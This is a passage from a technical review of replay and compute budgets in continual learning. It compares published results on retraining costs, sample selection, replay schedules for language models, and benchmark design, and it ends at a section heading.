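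Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging. With 200 images per class, replay scores 71.6%. Adding only the reset, which is meant to restore plasticity, gives 70.8%. Adding only the averaging gives 72.3%, and adding both gives 73.6%. The main results list 74.5% for the same setting, so differences of a point are uncertain. Moving weights back towards earlier values resembles Reptile, which helped in the language experiments described above.

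On the image datasets, the method takes about as long as plain replay. In the language test, it took 16% to 20% longer, which is more than the "negligible overhead" the paper describes. But it scored 0.45 with 80% of the data stored, compared with 0.38 for replay.

### When continual learning costs more than starting over

Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues point out that many companies periodically retrain their models from scratch, even though they usually have much less new data than old. Continual learning is supposed to take less compute, but Harun, Gallardo and colleagues (2023), in *How Efficient Are Today's Continual Learning Algorithms?*, found that several leading methods did not. They counted training updates, each a backward pass for one image, on ImageNet-1K divided into ten steps of 100 classes. A prediction counts as correct if the right class is among the top five.

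| Method | Updates (millions) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all data | 115 | 89.1 |
| DER (expanding network) | 213 | 82.9 |
| WA | 133 | 81.1 |
| BiC | 120 | 73.2 |
| iCaRL | 80 | 44.0 |
| REMIND | 59 | 79.4 |

This DER adds a new feature network at every step and is unrelated to the distillation method of the same name in the earlier comparison. Its network ends up with ten times as many weights as the ordinary one, so the number of updates understates its compute. REMIND, by contrast, freezes the early layers and replays compressed features, which also reduces the compute per update.

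The comparison is harsh in one respect, because the 115 million updates, about 90 passes over the dataset, produce only a final model. Retraining for 90 passes after each of the nine later steps would take roughly 620 million updates, almost three times as many as DER. These methods therefore require more training than starting over only if the intermediate models aren't needed. Most of them were also limited to 20,000 stored images, so their lower accuracy is weak evidence about how a learner that keeps everything would perform.

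### Matching a retrained model in fewer iterations

Verwimp and colleagues drop the storage limit and ask how quickly an existing model can catch up with one trained from scratch on all the data. They measure the saving as

speed-up = iterations the from-scratch run needs for its final accuracy / iterations the continued run needs for the same accuracy

If the from-scratch run takes 10,000 iterations and the continued run 4,000, the speed-up is 2.5. Both runs use the same network and batch size, so an iteration takes the same compute in each. The calculation leaves out the old model's training, which is already complete.

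Their main example is a ResNet-18 that has learned 70 classes of CIFAR-100 and must add the other 30. Simply continuing to train it on all 100 classes never matches the from-scratch run. Verwimp and colleagues then tested four changes:

- **Starting weights.** Multiply the old weights by 0.4 and add a small random amount. This method, called shrink and perturb, keeps some of what the network has learned but makes it easier to change.
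- **Loss.** Add a penalty of 0.01 × ‖weights − initial random weights‖², which keeps the weights from moving too far from where the original training began.
- **Choice of data.** Draw the easiest 10% and the hardest 10% of old images a tenth as often as the rest. The network has little left to learn from the easiest and never learns the hardest.
- **Learning rate.** Let the learning rate fall to its minimum in a quarter of the usual number of iterations.

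| Change | Continued: best accuracy (%) | Continued: speed-up | From scratch with the same change: speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | target not reached | 1.00 |
| Starting weights | 66.4 | 1.20 | target not reached |
| Loss | 68.6 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| Choice of data | 66.7 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Learning rate | 64.2 | target not reached | target not reached |
| First three | 69.5 | 1.84 | 1.52 |
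| All four | 68.3 | 5.32 | target not reached |

The changes to the loss and the data help a new network nearly as much as an old one, so they are mostly general improvements to training. The old model's advantage is that it can learn on a short schedule. With all four changes, the continued run passes the 65.9% target, while a new network with the same changes reaches only 63.7%. The continued run is about 3.5 times as fast as the best from-scratch run in the table.

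The paper's headline speed-up is a more conservative 2.7. When the schedule was half as long and the from-scratch run also used the new loss, the speed-up was 2.3 with 30% of the classes old and 2.65 with 90% old. On four other image datasets, the speed-up over ordinary training ranged from 2.2 to 3.1.

These figures depend on requiring exactly the same accuracy. A from-scratch run with half the schedule reached 67.1%, compared with 67.9% for the full schedule. An organisation that can accept a loss of 0.8 points could therefore save half the compute without using its old model.

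Changing the replay ratio so that new images filled half of each batch, instead of the 30% that random sampling gives, made almost no difference. Old images had smaller gradients than new ones at the start of training, but this difference disappeared after about 100 iterations, so in a long run both kinds of data soon become equally useful.

The evidence for shrink and perturb is mixed. Verwimp and colleagues found that it helped when they added new classes once, but in Cho and colleagues' ten-step stream it scored about a point below plain replay with 200 or 500 images per class. The complete set of four changes did work when classes were added repeatedly. Verwimp and colleagues started with 50 classes and added five at a time, and the continued model trained faster than a new one at every step, by a growing margin.

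Even a constant threefold speed-up only postpones the problem of a growing store. A learner with a fixed budget could keep up with a store three times as large, but beyond that it would have to start leaving data out.

### The price of thirteen updates

More recently, Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, measured the compute needed for different amounts of replay, comparing updates with and without replay against a fresh retrain on all the data. The experiment trained a "cartridge". When a language model reads a text, it stores internal vectors for every token and uses them as it writes. A cartridge is a smaller set of such vectors, trained so that the model answers as if it had read the full text. The model itself, Llama-3.1-8B, stays frozen.

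The first cartridge covered one patient's medical record. Shepard then added thirteen more records one at a time, each time continuing from the previous cartridge. The last column shows accuracy on 280 questions about all fourteen records.

| Update | Compute of the last update, relative to a fresh retrain | Accuracy after 13 updates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0 | 35.0 |
| No replay | about 0.07 | 37.5 |
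| Half of the old data replayed | about 0.5 | 51.8 |
| All of the old data replayed | 1.06 | 52.5 |
| Fresh retrain | 1 | 46.4 |

The compute needed for an update depends almost entirely on how much data it trains on. At the thirteenth update, training without replay uses one of the fourteen records, and training with half replay uses the equivalent of 7.5. Full replay uses all fourteen, as retraining from scratch does, so continuing from the old cartridge saves no compute.

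Updates without replay used little compute but left the cartridge about as inaccurate as if Shepard had never updated it. Half replay appeared to do as well as full replay with half the compute, but the experiment used one random seed and can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points. The apparent lead of both over the fresh retrain may therefore be chance, though it could also be real, because the replayed cartridges had trained on the older records many times.

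As with the ImageNet methods, the saving depends on how often someone needs an up-to-date version. Thirteen half-replay updates train on the equivalent of 58.5 records in total. Thirteen fresh retrains would use 104, but a single retrain at the end would use only 14.

A learner with a fixed budget could not keep replaying half of a growing store, and Shepard did not test any fraction between zero and half. Up to the fourth update, the cartridges with and without replay were indistinguishable, so a short experiment would not have revealed the problem.

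### Looking up stored samples

A learner can also use old data without training on it again. Prabhu, Cai and colleagues built a classifier called ACM, for Adaptive Continual Memory, which came up earlier in the near-future tests. For each incoming image, it does the following:

1. A frozen ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-1K, and a small network trained before the stream begins turn the image into 256 numbers, its features.
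2. ACM finds the k stored images with the most similar features.
3. It predicts the label that is most common among them.
4. When the correct label arrives, it stores the features and the label.

Every past image can influence a prediction as soon as ACM has stored it, so coverage in the sense used so far no longer matters. ACM uses an approximate search because comparing each new image with tens of millions of others would be slow. The search links similar items in a graph and moves from item to item towards the closest match, which takes a few hundred comparisons instead of 30 million. The work grows with the logarithm of the store's size, so each doubling adds about the same small amount. At 40 million images, a lookup takes 5 to 8 milliseconds on a 16-core processor, while computing the features takes about 10.

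Prabhu, Cai and colleagues compared ACM with replay methods that could draw on everything stored but made only one update per incoming batch. ACM's online accuracy was 35 points higher on the landmarks and 5 points higher on CLOC. On held-out images from the past, it led by about 20 points on both.

ACM's lead on held-out images is the more reliable result. Runs of identical labels help ACM more than the replay methods, because ACM can use each label immediately while they update once every 64 or 128 images. In the near-future tests, ACM led only on the landmarks.

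The same experiments support the argument that compute limits replay. Letting the replay methods store all 39 million CLOC photographs instead of 40,000 barely changed their online accuracy.

The paper says that ACM never forgets, because an image that appears again gets the label stored with it. This is guaranteed only if ACM uses a single neighbour and the search finds the stored copy. With more neighbours, the others can outvote the correct label. Accuracy on old classes can also fall as similar images from new classes are added to the store.

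A more serious limitation is that ACM depends on fixed pretrained features. If the frozen network gives two landmarks nearly identical features, storing more pictures of them will not separate them. Training only the last layer has the same weakness. The lookup itself still contributes a lot, since replacing it with a fixed classifier lowered accuracy on the landmarks by 20 to 30 points, even with stronger pretrained networks. On CLOC, other classifiers that learned from the same features fell to chance level.

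Improving the network during the stream would bring the compute problem back. Each change to its weights makes the stored features outdated, and recomputing them requires a forward pass on every stored image. For CLOC, that takes as much compute as training on 13 million images, and it grows as more images are stored. Prabhu, Cai and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

Lookup also moves some computation from training to prediction, making every prediction about 50% slower than with the ResNet-50 alone. Prabhu, Cai and colleagues estimate that ACM could process video at 30 frames per second for 71 years before the search became too slow. By then it would have stored about 67 billion frames, some 1,700 times as many as in their largest test. At about 900 GB a year, the features would fill 64 terabytes, and graph searches usually need fast memory rather than cheap disks.

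### Language models that keep experience outside their weights

Most language-model agents run with frozen weights because frequent updates are expensive, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), so they can adapt only through the text they receive, such as saved notes or records of earlier tasks. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such systems adapt over sequences of related tasks, such as answering questions about an unfamiliar database. It measured each system's gain from past experience as a share of the possible improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% when it kept its whole history in view and 18.2% when it kept notes, while a system that maintains a written playbook gained 8.6% and cost the most. The tasks were of medium length, as Asawa (2026) notes in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, and the benchmark has not yet covered methods that update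 weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares text-based methods with weight updates on Qwen3-8B, giving every method the same compute budget per stage. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions, raised performance on financial questions by almost 40% but lost nearly all of this during the next stage, on biology. A form of distillation that updates the weights was the only method to finish all three subjects at or above its starting level. But when facts on Wikipedia changed, GEPA learned the new ones best, while distillation halved the model's score on facts that had stayed the same.

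## How to spend a limited replay budget in language models

The distillation method that held up best in that comparison replayed no old data. Methods that add replay need a way to allocate the small amount that the compute budget allows. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested different ways to divide replay among a language model's earlier domains, choose the samples, and set the timing and amount of replay. Few of them count the compute used to choose the samples.

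### Dividing replay among earlier domains

If the amount of replay per stage stays constant, each earlier domain gets less as domains accumulate. Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, measured this effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained in turn on logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following.

Each domain has its own teacher, an expert model that other developers had fine-tuned from the same starting model. In a training step, the learner generates four answers to each of 32 prompts and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the tokens in those answers. A replay step works the same way, except that the prompts come from an earlier domain and the teacher is a copy of the learner saved at the end of the previous stage. Replay therefore requires storing the old prompts and one old model, but no old answers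 or experts. However, it can't restore what the learner had already forgotten when that copy was saved.

Every stage after the first has 21 steps on the new domain. With a shared budget, the learner adds 7 replay steps per stage and divides them among the earlier domains. Over the whole sequence, logic gets 16 replay steps, mathematics 7, code 4 and safety 1. With a fixed share, every earlier domain gets 7 replay steps in every stage, so the stages have 7, 14, 21 and 28 replay steps, or 70 in total. For b steps per domain and K stages, the total is

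b × K(K − 1)/2

which grows quadratically, as full replay does. After 15 stages, the learner would have taken 735 replay steps and only 315 steps on new domains. Qiu also tried a smaller fixed share of 3 steps, starting in the third stage, which comes to 34 replay steps.

| Domain | No replay (%) | Shared: replay steps | Shared (%) | Fixed 3: replay steps | Fixed 3 (%) | Fixed 7: replay steps | Fixed 7 (%) |
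|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 42.70 | 16 | 45.89 | 16 | 45.59 | 28 | 45.82 |
| Mathematics | 32.66 | 7 | 35.32 | 9 | 38.04 | 21 | 38.37 |
| Code | 61.16 | 4 | 63.71 | 6 | 65.32 | 14 | 67.52 |
| Safety | 39.30 | 1 | 48.66 | 3 | 51.75 | 7 | 53.34 |
| Instruction following | 36.34 | 0 | 36.29 | 0 | 35.76 | 0 | 35.10 |
| Average of 14 tests | 42.87 | 28 | 46.66 | 34 | 48.12 | 70 | 48.95 |

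Without replay, the model ends 6.2 points below one trained on all five domains together. The shared budget closes 3.8 points of this gap. The fixed share of 7 closes 6.1 points in the run shown here and 5.8 on average over two training runs.

Scores vary enough when only the evaluation is repeated that differences below about 0.5 points are meaningless. Training variation is larger, since a second run of the same configuration changed the average by up to 0.75 points. Qiu's error margins imply that a difference between two configurations trained once each is reliable only if it is at least about 1.5 points. The fixed share of 7 beat the shared budget by 2.3 points, which is above this threshold, while the fixed share of 3 beat it by 1.45 points, which is borderline.

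The fixed share of 3 is still the more informative comparison, because it has only 6 more replay steps than the shared budget. Logic gets 16 steps under both rules and scores about the same. Mathematics, code and safety each get 2 more steps under the fixed share and score 1.6 to 3.1 points higher. But the shared budget also repeated prompts more often. It used 13 different groups of prompts in 28 replay steps, while the fixed share of 3 used 31 groups in 34 steps. Some of the gain may come from more varied prompts, which a shared budget could also have without extra compute.

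More replay lowered the score on the newest domain. With the fixed share of 7, the last stage had more replay steps than steps on new data, and instruction following ended 1.2 points lower than with the shared budget.

The fixed share of 7 also preserved a fault in the safety expert, which answered only 25% of harmless requests in one test and refused most of the others. Models trained with that share answered at most 27%, while models trained with the shared budget answered at least 71%. The average score doesn't reflect this difference because two of the three safety tests reward only refusal. When Qiu gave equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, the shared budget scored about a point higher, though a difference that small could be due to chance. The fixed share of 7 still led by 1.6 points on the 11 tests outside safety.

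On four A100s, training took 3.4 hours without replay, 4.1 with the shared budget and 5.8 with the fixed share of 7. A learner with the same compute budget at every stage would eventually have to shrink each domain's share.

### Replaying the most surprising samples

If each domain gets only a few replayed samples, choosing them well might make up for the small number. Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, tested a rule that favours text the model predicts badly. They measured a sample's surprise as the model's average loss per token. The learner scores every sample of a new task and stores the most surprising ones, with an equal quota for each task. During later tasks, it replays samples drawn at random from this small store.

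The main test is a sequence of 15 language tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic and judging whether a film review is positive. Each task has 1,000 training samples, and the store holds 300 samples in total. The learner trains T5, an older language model, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The table shows final accuracy averaged over all tasks. In the last two columns, the learner also uses a running average of its trained weights, as Weight Space Consolidation does.

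| New samples per replayed sample | Random (%) | Surprising (%) | Random, averaged weights (%) | Surprising, averaged weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.35 | 74.22 | 74.79 | 76.12 |
| 4 | 72.26 | 73.00 | 73.76 | 75.01 |
| 8 | 69.10 | 70.70 | 71.00 | 72.69 |
| 16 | 66.62 | 68.36 | 68.34 | 69.42 |

At the same amount of replay, storing surprising samples rather than random ones adds 0.7 to 1.7 points. The gain is larger when replay is scarce without weight averaging, but with averaging it is smallest at the lowest replay rate, at 1.1 points. The paper's text gives 2.48 points for this last case, which doesn't match its table. Averaging the weights improves random replay about as much as storing surprising samples does, or more.

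Accuracy depends heavily on how the learner measures surprise. When Hazard and colleagues computed it only on the label instead of the whole sequence, accuracy fell to 61.2%. They suggest that the store then fills with examples from the few classes whose labels are hardest to predict, leaving out other classes. This resembles the earlier result for images, where selecting samples with high label loss also did worse than selecting at random.

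Results on other models and tasks vary widely. With Llama-3.1-8B, surprise replay reached 68.5% on the 15 tasks and ordinary replay reached 50.5%, but Hazard and colleagues tested only one task order. In a small test of continual pretraining on five academic subjects, average perplexity was about the same with surprising samples (15.72) as with random ones (15.66).

### A hundred thousand facts with four replays each

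A longer stream gives a better idea of how little replay a model can manage with. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAMR*, trained Qwen3-8B on 100,000 factual questions and answers that arrived one at a time. CAMR is a method that makes one update per new fact and adds at most four stored facts to it:

1. It searches the store for facts similar to the new one and leaves out any that contradict it or are out of date.
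2. A small separate network decides how to use the four places. It can fill them all at random, reserve up to two for related facts, or skip training on the new fact if it duplicates one the model already knows.
3. CAMR measures how the update changed the loss on the new fact and on up to four old facts that it kept out of the batch. It uses the result to train the small network.

In this stream, CAMR filled the places at random for 70% of arriving facts. For the other 30%, it reserved some places for related facts. It never skipped a fact, because the stream contained no duplicates that qualified for skipping.

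Yang and colleagues compared CAMR with a learner that collects new facts in blocks of up to 375 and replays its whole history with each block. They counted one "presentation" each time either learner trained on a fact.

| Facts received | CAMR: presentations | Full history: presentations |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 14,801 | 13,500 |
| 10,000 | 49,516 | 141,625 |
| 50,000 | 246,364 | 3,440,625 |
| 100,000 | 494,424 | 13,682,125 |

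Doubling the stream from 50,000 to 100,000 facts doubles CAMR's total and quadruples that of full replay. By the end, full replay has used 28 times as many presentations. These are the accuracies after 100,000 facts:

| Method | Weights trained | Original questions (%) | Rephrased questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMR | all | 92.9 | 82.8 |
| Random replay | all | 89.1 | 80.9 |
| Full history | LoRA only | 92.1 | 83.5 |
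| CAMR | LoRA only | 82.5 | 71.1 |
| Random replay | LoRA only | 41.6 | 38.7 |

CAMR matched full replay here, and after 150,000 facts it was ahead by 3.8 points on the original questions and 9.1 on the rephrased ones. But CAMR trained all the weights, while full replay trained only LoRA matrices. When both used LoRA, full replay won by almost 10 points on the original questions, even though CAMR could then replay eight facts per arrival instead of four. So the experiment does not show that a few replays are as good as full replay when everything else is equal.

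The difference in compute is also smaller than the difference in presentations. LoRA needs no weight gradients for the frozen part of the model, so training on a sample takes about two thirds as much compute as full fine-tuning. Full replay therefore used roughly 18 times as much training compute as CAMR. CAMR's saving is still large, but random replay achieves it too. With the same volume of replay and all weights trained, random replay ended less than 4 points behind CAMR on the original questions.

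Random replay works this well even though the rehearsal formula implies that, with four random draws per arrival, the model has never replayed about a fifth of the facts. Most of those facts arrived recently, so the model has had little time to forget them.

The evidence that CAMR's selection improves on random replay is mixed. On the original questions, it beat random replay by 5.7 points after 3,000 facts, 0.7 after 50,000 and 3.8 after 100,000. In a separate test with limits of 4, 8 and 16 replayed facts per arrival, its lead never exceeded 0.6 points. CAMR did better on a sequence of four tasks (financial questions, mathematics, programming and summarising dialogues), where it beat random replay by 2.7 to 9.1 points. Under LoRA it scored twice as high as random replay, but that run used double CAMR's usual replay limit and its own learning-rate schedule, so selection may explain only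 part of the gap.

With a limit of four, replaying only the stored facts most similar to the new one did worse than random replay, reaching 80.4% against 93.6%. A learner that always picks the new fact's neighbours replays too little of the rest of its store.

### Early, late or evenly spread

A learner can also vary when it replays the same set of samples. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* by training Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to label the sentiment of a text with codes. Training took 128 updates with 16 new records each. The models also replayed 228 old records, 10% of all the records they trained on. These old records always came in the same order, either spread evenly over the run or all in its first or second half.

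Ma and colleagues also varied the amount of replay, spreading the old records evenly. They added replay to the new data rather than replacing any of it, so 20% replay means 25% more training. The table gives results for Mistral, averaged over eight runs. The last column is the average change in loss on old data during training, and a negative number means the model improved on that data.

| Replay | Old answers kept (%) | New task (%) | Average change in old loss |
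|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 92.5 | +0.74 |
| 2%, even | 84.2 | 93.5 | −0.30 |
| 5%, even | 97.3 | 93.3 | −0.47 |
| 10%, even | 98.4 | 93.7 | −0.55 |
| 20%, even | 98.9 | 91.4 | −0.61 |
| 10%, first half | 96.7 | 90.4 | −0.58 |
| 10%, second half | 97.8 | 91.0 | +0.05 |

The timing of replay hardly affected how many old answers the model kept at the end. The three schedules with 10% replay differed by at most three answers out of 184, though the test has only 23 prompts, repeated over eight runs. With late replay, however, loss on the old tasks rose by about 1.0 per token at its peak, multiplying perplexity by 2.7, before replay brought it down again. Anyone using the model halfway through training would probably have found it much worse at those tasks.

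Early replay gave the lowest average loss, but only five of its eight runs passed all the checks on old and new performance, whereas each of the other two schedules passed in all eight. Spreading replay evenly gave the highest score on the new task, although the differences of about 3 points are uncertain. It is a sensible default because it needs no extra compute and avoids the temporary loss.

As in the pretraining experiments, the first few percent of replay prevented most of the forgetting. Going from no replay to 2% saved 81 points, and going from 5% to 20% saved less than 2. The Qwen results tell us little about the best amount or schedule of replay, because the model kept 99% of its old answers without any replay and 100% with every amount and schedule of ordinary replay. Late replay did again raise its average loss.

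Replay did less well in a wider test. In separate runs, Ma and colleagues added two more sets of 60 old prompts each and required the model to give exactly the right answer and then stop. With 10% replay, Mistral kept 98% of its answers on the original 23 prompts but only 74% on the added sets.

When the new task was extracting structured data instead of assigning codes, replay lowered exact accuracy on the additional prompts from 98% to 75%. Some of these errors changed only the form of the answer. Still, replaying a small sample can protect the behaviour in that sample while disturbing other old behaviour, and a test too similar to the replayed records won't detect the disturbance.

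### Postponing all replay to the end

Qiu tested an extreme form of late replay, in which the model learned all five domains without replay and then went through a 35-step "recovery" stage with prompts from every domain. The teacher for each domain was the model saved at the end of that domain's stage. Over two training runs, recovery closed 5.9 points of the 6.2-point gap to joint training, about the same as the fixed share of 7, but with half as many replay steps and in 4.5 hours instead of 5.8. Doubling the recovery stage to 70 steps did not improve the result.

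Recovery requires storing a model from every stage, which Qiu treats as its main disadvantage, but this hardly matters when storage is cheap. A model with 1.5 billion weights takes about 3 GB at two bytes per weight, which costs 6 cents a month at the cloud price used earlier. If only the final model matters, recovery is therefore a better use of compute than the fixed share of 7.

Without replay, however, the intermediate models are much worse. The average on the logic, mathematics and code tests fell from 49.1% to 39.5% during the safety stage, while models with shared replay scored between 48.2% and 49.2% at the same point. A service that deploys the model after every stage would need replay throughout.

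Stored experts can be merged without any of this training. Qiu merged the five experts with TIES, which combines the largest weight changes from each, and the merged model scored 52.3%, compared with 49.0% for joint training. This set-up is unusually favourable to merging, because all the experts came from the same model and differ from it very little.

### A replay schedule with growing gaps

People remember material longer if they review it at increasing intervals. *MSSR* (Lu, He et al., 2026) applies this idea to replay. It gives each stored sample a "memory strength" that starts at 1 and fades over time, faster if the model's loss on the sample is high. Replaying the sample resets its strength to 1 and slows its later fading. The learner is more likely to replay samples with low strength.

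A schedule decides when to replay and how much. The gaps between replays grow, for example from 1 to 2, 4, 7 and 15, and the replay ratio at training step t falls according to

ratio = λ₀ × e^(−βt) + λ_min

where λ₀ sets the amount of replay at the start, β sets how fast it declines, and λ_min is a minimum that the ratio never drops below. The method worked best with λ₀ between 0.1 and 0.2.

Lu and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on three datasets in sequence: general instructions, school mathematics and competition mathematics. Compared with replay at fixed intervals, the schedule alone raised the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points, the sampling rule alone by 0.4 to 1.0, and both together by 1.4 to 1.7. On a sequence of 11 tasks, the complete method raised the mean score of Qwen2.5-7B by about 4 points. The largest gain was on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science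 questions, from 43% to 57% accuracy.

The size of the scheduling effect is uncertain. The advantage of growing gaps over fixed ones is 2.4 points in one table and 4.5 in another, and the results include no measure of variation between runs.

A falling replay ratio also seems to conflict with Qiu's result that the total replay needed grows with the number of earlier domains. Lengthening the gaps between reviews assumes that old knowledge becomes more stable with each review. This is plausible for samples the model has replayed several times, but a domain it has just finished learning has had no reviews. If the ratio kept falling as new domains arrived, recent domains would get very little replay, as safety did under Qiu's shared budget. Lu and colleagues' minimum ratio limits this problem but does not remove it, because a growing number of domains must share that minimum.

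### Charging selection for its own compute

Of the three methods here that select samples, only MSSR has a reported measurement of its selection overhead. Hazard and colleagues acknowledge that computing surprise takes an extra forward pass over every new dataset, but they compare methods at equal amounts of replay, not equal compute. Yang and colleagues leave out CAMR's loss measurements when they count its training compute. In the image experiments with 400 iterations per step, compute-heavy selection did worse than simple replay once the compute used for selection counted toward the budget.

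The SuRe table lets us estimate the effect of counting scoring toward the compute budget. Scoring a sample takes a forward pass, which uses at least a third of the compute of training on it, or about half with LoRA. Scoring 1,000 new samples therefore uses as much compute as replaying at least 333 old ones. At the lowest replay rate in the table, the learner replays about 63 old samples per 1,000 new ones. Without scoring, it could replay almost 400 with the same compute.

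| New samples per replayed sample | Surprising samples (%) | Old samples per 1,000 new ones that random replay could afford | Random replay at equal compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 68.4 | 396 | 72 to 73 |
| 8 | 70.7 | 458 | about 73 |
| 4 | 73.0 | 583 | probably above 73.4 |

The last column interpolates between the measured results for random replay, except in the bottom row, where the amount of replay the compute budget allows is beyond the tested range. At equal compute, random replay outperforms selection by surprise by about 4 points when replay is scarcest. Selecting by surprise would be worthwhile only if the learner got the surprise scores without extra compute, or if something other than compute limited the number of replayed samples.

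In pretraining, the scores could require no extra compute, because the training loss already covers every token of the text, but surprise made no difference there. In the classification tasks, ordinary training presumably provides only the loss on the label, and selecting by that loss gave the worst results.

CAMR's advantage over random replay also looks doubtful once its uncounted compute is included. CAMR measures the loss on the new fact and four old ones before and after every update, which takes ten forward passes, while the update trains on at most five facts. These measurements increase the training compute by up to two thirds. Random replay could use that compute to replay about seven old facts for each new one instead of four. In the test of different replay limits, random replay with eight facts reached 96.6%, while CAMR with four reached 94.0%. If training also uses a second wording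 of each fact, the measurements add only a third, but random replay would probably still be slightly ahead.

Qiu's experiments involve a similar trade-off in how the learner trains on replayed samples, rather than in which samples it replays. On replay steps, the learner can match its old version's internal states as well as its output probabilities. With the shared budget, using all of these additions raised the average by 1.0 point and training time by 1.4 hours. Moving from the shared budget to the fixed share of 7 raised the average by 2.3 points and training time by 1.7 hours, so replaying more was the better use of time. With either fixed share, the additions made no measurable difference to the average.

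MSSR has the strongest case that its gains justify its extra compute. It uses losses that training already produces, so it needs no extra passes through the model. Lu and colleagues gave every replay strategy the same number of updates and found that the sampling rule alone added 3% to training time, while the complete method added 5%. Training fixed replay for 5% longer would probably not close the gap of 1.4 to 1.7 points between it and MSSR. The sampling rule in aL-SAR works on a similar principle, and its gains also justified the small amount of extra compute. Rules of this kind are worth trying under a tight compute budget, but a rule that needs extra forward passes should first beat random replay that uses the same compute to replay more samples.

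## How to design a benchmark with a fixed iteration budget

The experiments described so far all limit or count training, but under different rules, so a method that wins in one might lose in another. The table compares ten of these experiments.

| Experiment | Budget counted in | Budget applies to | Do methods pay for extra passes? | Does replay displace new data? | Reference run | Main measure |
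|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhu and colleagues | iterations | each step | yes, with fewer iterations | yes | new run on all stored data, C × t iterations | accuracy after each step |
| Ghunaim and colleagues | compute relative to plain replay | each incoming batch | yes, with skipped batches | no | none | online accuracy |
| Seo and colleagues | FLOPs and bytes | whole run | yes, with fewer updates | no | none | average and final accuracy |
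| Zhang and colleagues | FLOPs, expressed as iterations | each step | yes | yes | all data at once | final accuracy |
| *TiC-LM* | tokens | each month | no | yes | new model about every two years | regret |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | tokens | each update | no extra passes | yes | old and new data together | loss on old and new data |
| Abbes and colleagues | new tokens | each language | replay counts as extra compute | no | none | retained and learned loss |
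| Cho and colleagues | epochs | each step | no, but they report training time | no | new model on the same stored data | average accuracy |
| Verwimp and colleagues | iterations to a target accuracy | whole run | no extra passes | yes | new model on all data | speed-up |
| Qiu | training steps | each stage | no, but Qiu reports training time | no | all domains together, 208 steps | average of 14 tests |

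Most of these experiments set the budget per step, and seven of the ten include a model trained from scratch or on all the data together. They differ most in whether extra passes count against the budget and whether replay displaces new data. Both choices can change the result. For example, distillation loses a quarter of its iterations if its extra forward pass counts against the budget, and none if it doesn't.

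### Setting the limit

A limit on the iterations in each step suits a service that has to update its model on schedule. If a benchmark fixes only the total, a learner can save its whole budget for the last step and train on everything at once, so unused iterations should expire at the end of each step. A method too slow for the stream also shouldn't be allowed to queue unused data for later, because, as Arockiaraj and colleagues point out, the queue would keep growing until it no longer fit in memory.

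Methods that run the same number of updates can use different amounts of compute. *Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for driving planners, the networks that choose a car's path. The benchmark starts with a planner treated as already deployed and updates it on seven groups of recorded driving scenarios, one group at a time. Every standard run has 32,420 updates, but replay adds stored samples to the new ones, so it processes 9.85 million samples, 19% more than the 8.28 million processed without replay. If replay were limited to 8.28 million samples, it could run only about 27,200 updates.

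Li, Mao and colleagues state that they match the number of updates, not compute. Their largest differences would probably remain if compute were matched. With one planner, replay raised the final driving score from 0.318 to 0.828 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and giving replay a sixth fewer updates would hardly undo that. With the other planner, replay led by 0.076 (95% interval −0.033 to 0.186), so even a small correction could matter.

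The simplest way to account for a method's extra compute is to count its forward and backward passes and convert them to ordinary iterations. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues chose not to reduce the token counts of distillation and elastic weight consolidation because their implementations might be inefficient. That is a good reason not to measure compute by running time, but the number of passes doesn't depend on how efficient the code is.

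Methods that search stored data need a compute limit for prediction as well as for learning. The protocol of Prabhu, Cai and colleagues sets a separate budget for each. Without the prediction budget, their lookup method would seem to use almost no compute, because most of its computation happens when it makes a prediction.

### Tuning outside the budget

Even if a benchmark enforces its limit on every step, a method can still use a hundred times as much compute through tuning. Researchers usually run the whole stream with many different settings, such as learning rates, and report the best result on that same stream. A deployed learner can't do this, because it would need its future data in advance. Cha and Cho (2024) note in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* that many studies even chose their settings on the test data.

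One proposed protocol uses two datasets, divided into the same number of steps and classes. On the first, each method runs with 30 random combinations of settings and five class orders per combination. The method then runs on the second dataset with the best combination.

The rankings changed with the dataset. On the 100 ImageNet classes used for tuning, newer methods generally did better than older ones, as their papers had reported. On 100 other ImageNet classes, FOSTER and MEMO, two of the newest, did significantly worse than the older WA, BiC and PODNet. The version of DER that expands its network did well on both. These experiments used buffers of 1,000 or 2,000 images and did not equalise compute, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a benchmark that stores all the data.

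Testing thirty combinations with five orders takes 150 runs, which for a stream of 16,000 iterations means 2.4 million iterations of tuning before the measured run begins. Every method, including plain replay, should get the same number of trials. A method with many settings will then be tuned less thoroughly, which is fair because tuning is part of the compute it needs.

Some benchmarks tune on the beginning of the stream instead. Ghunaim and colleagues use the first 5%, and *TiC-LM* uses the first 10 of its 114 months. This keeps later data out of tuning, but settings that work early may not work later. For example, if every month so far gets an equal share of training, the newest month gets 10% in month 10 but only 0.9% in month 114. This rule could perform well throughout the tuning period and fail afterwards.

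A separate dataset with the same coverage at each step avoids this problem. *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (2026) applies Cha and Cho's approach to language models. It chooses its settings on one small model and one set of questions, then keeps the main settings fixed in the other tests.

### Why the final score is not enough

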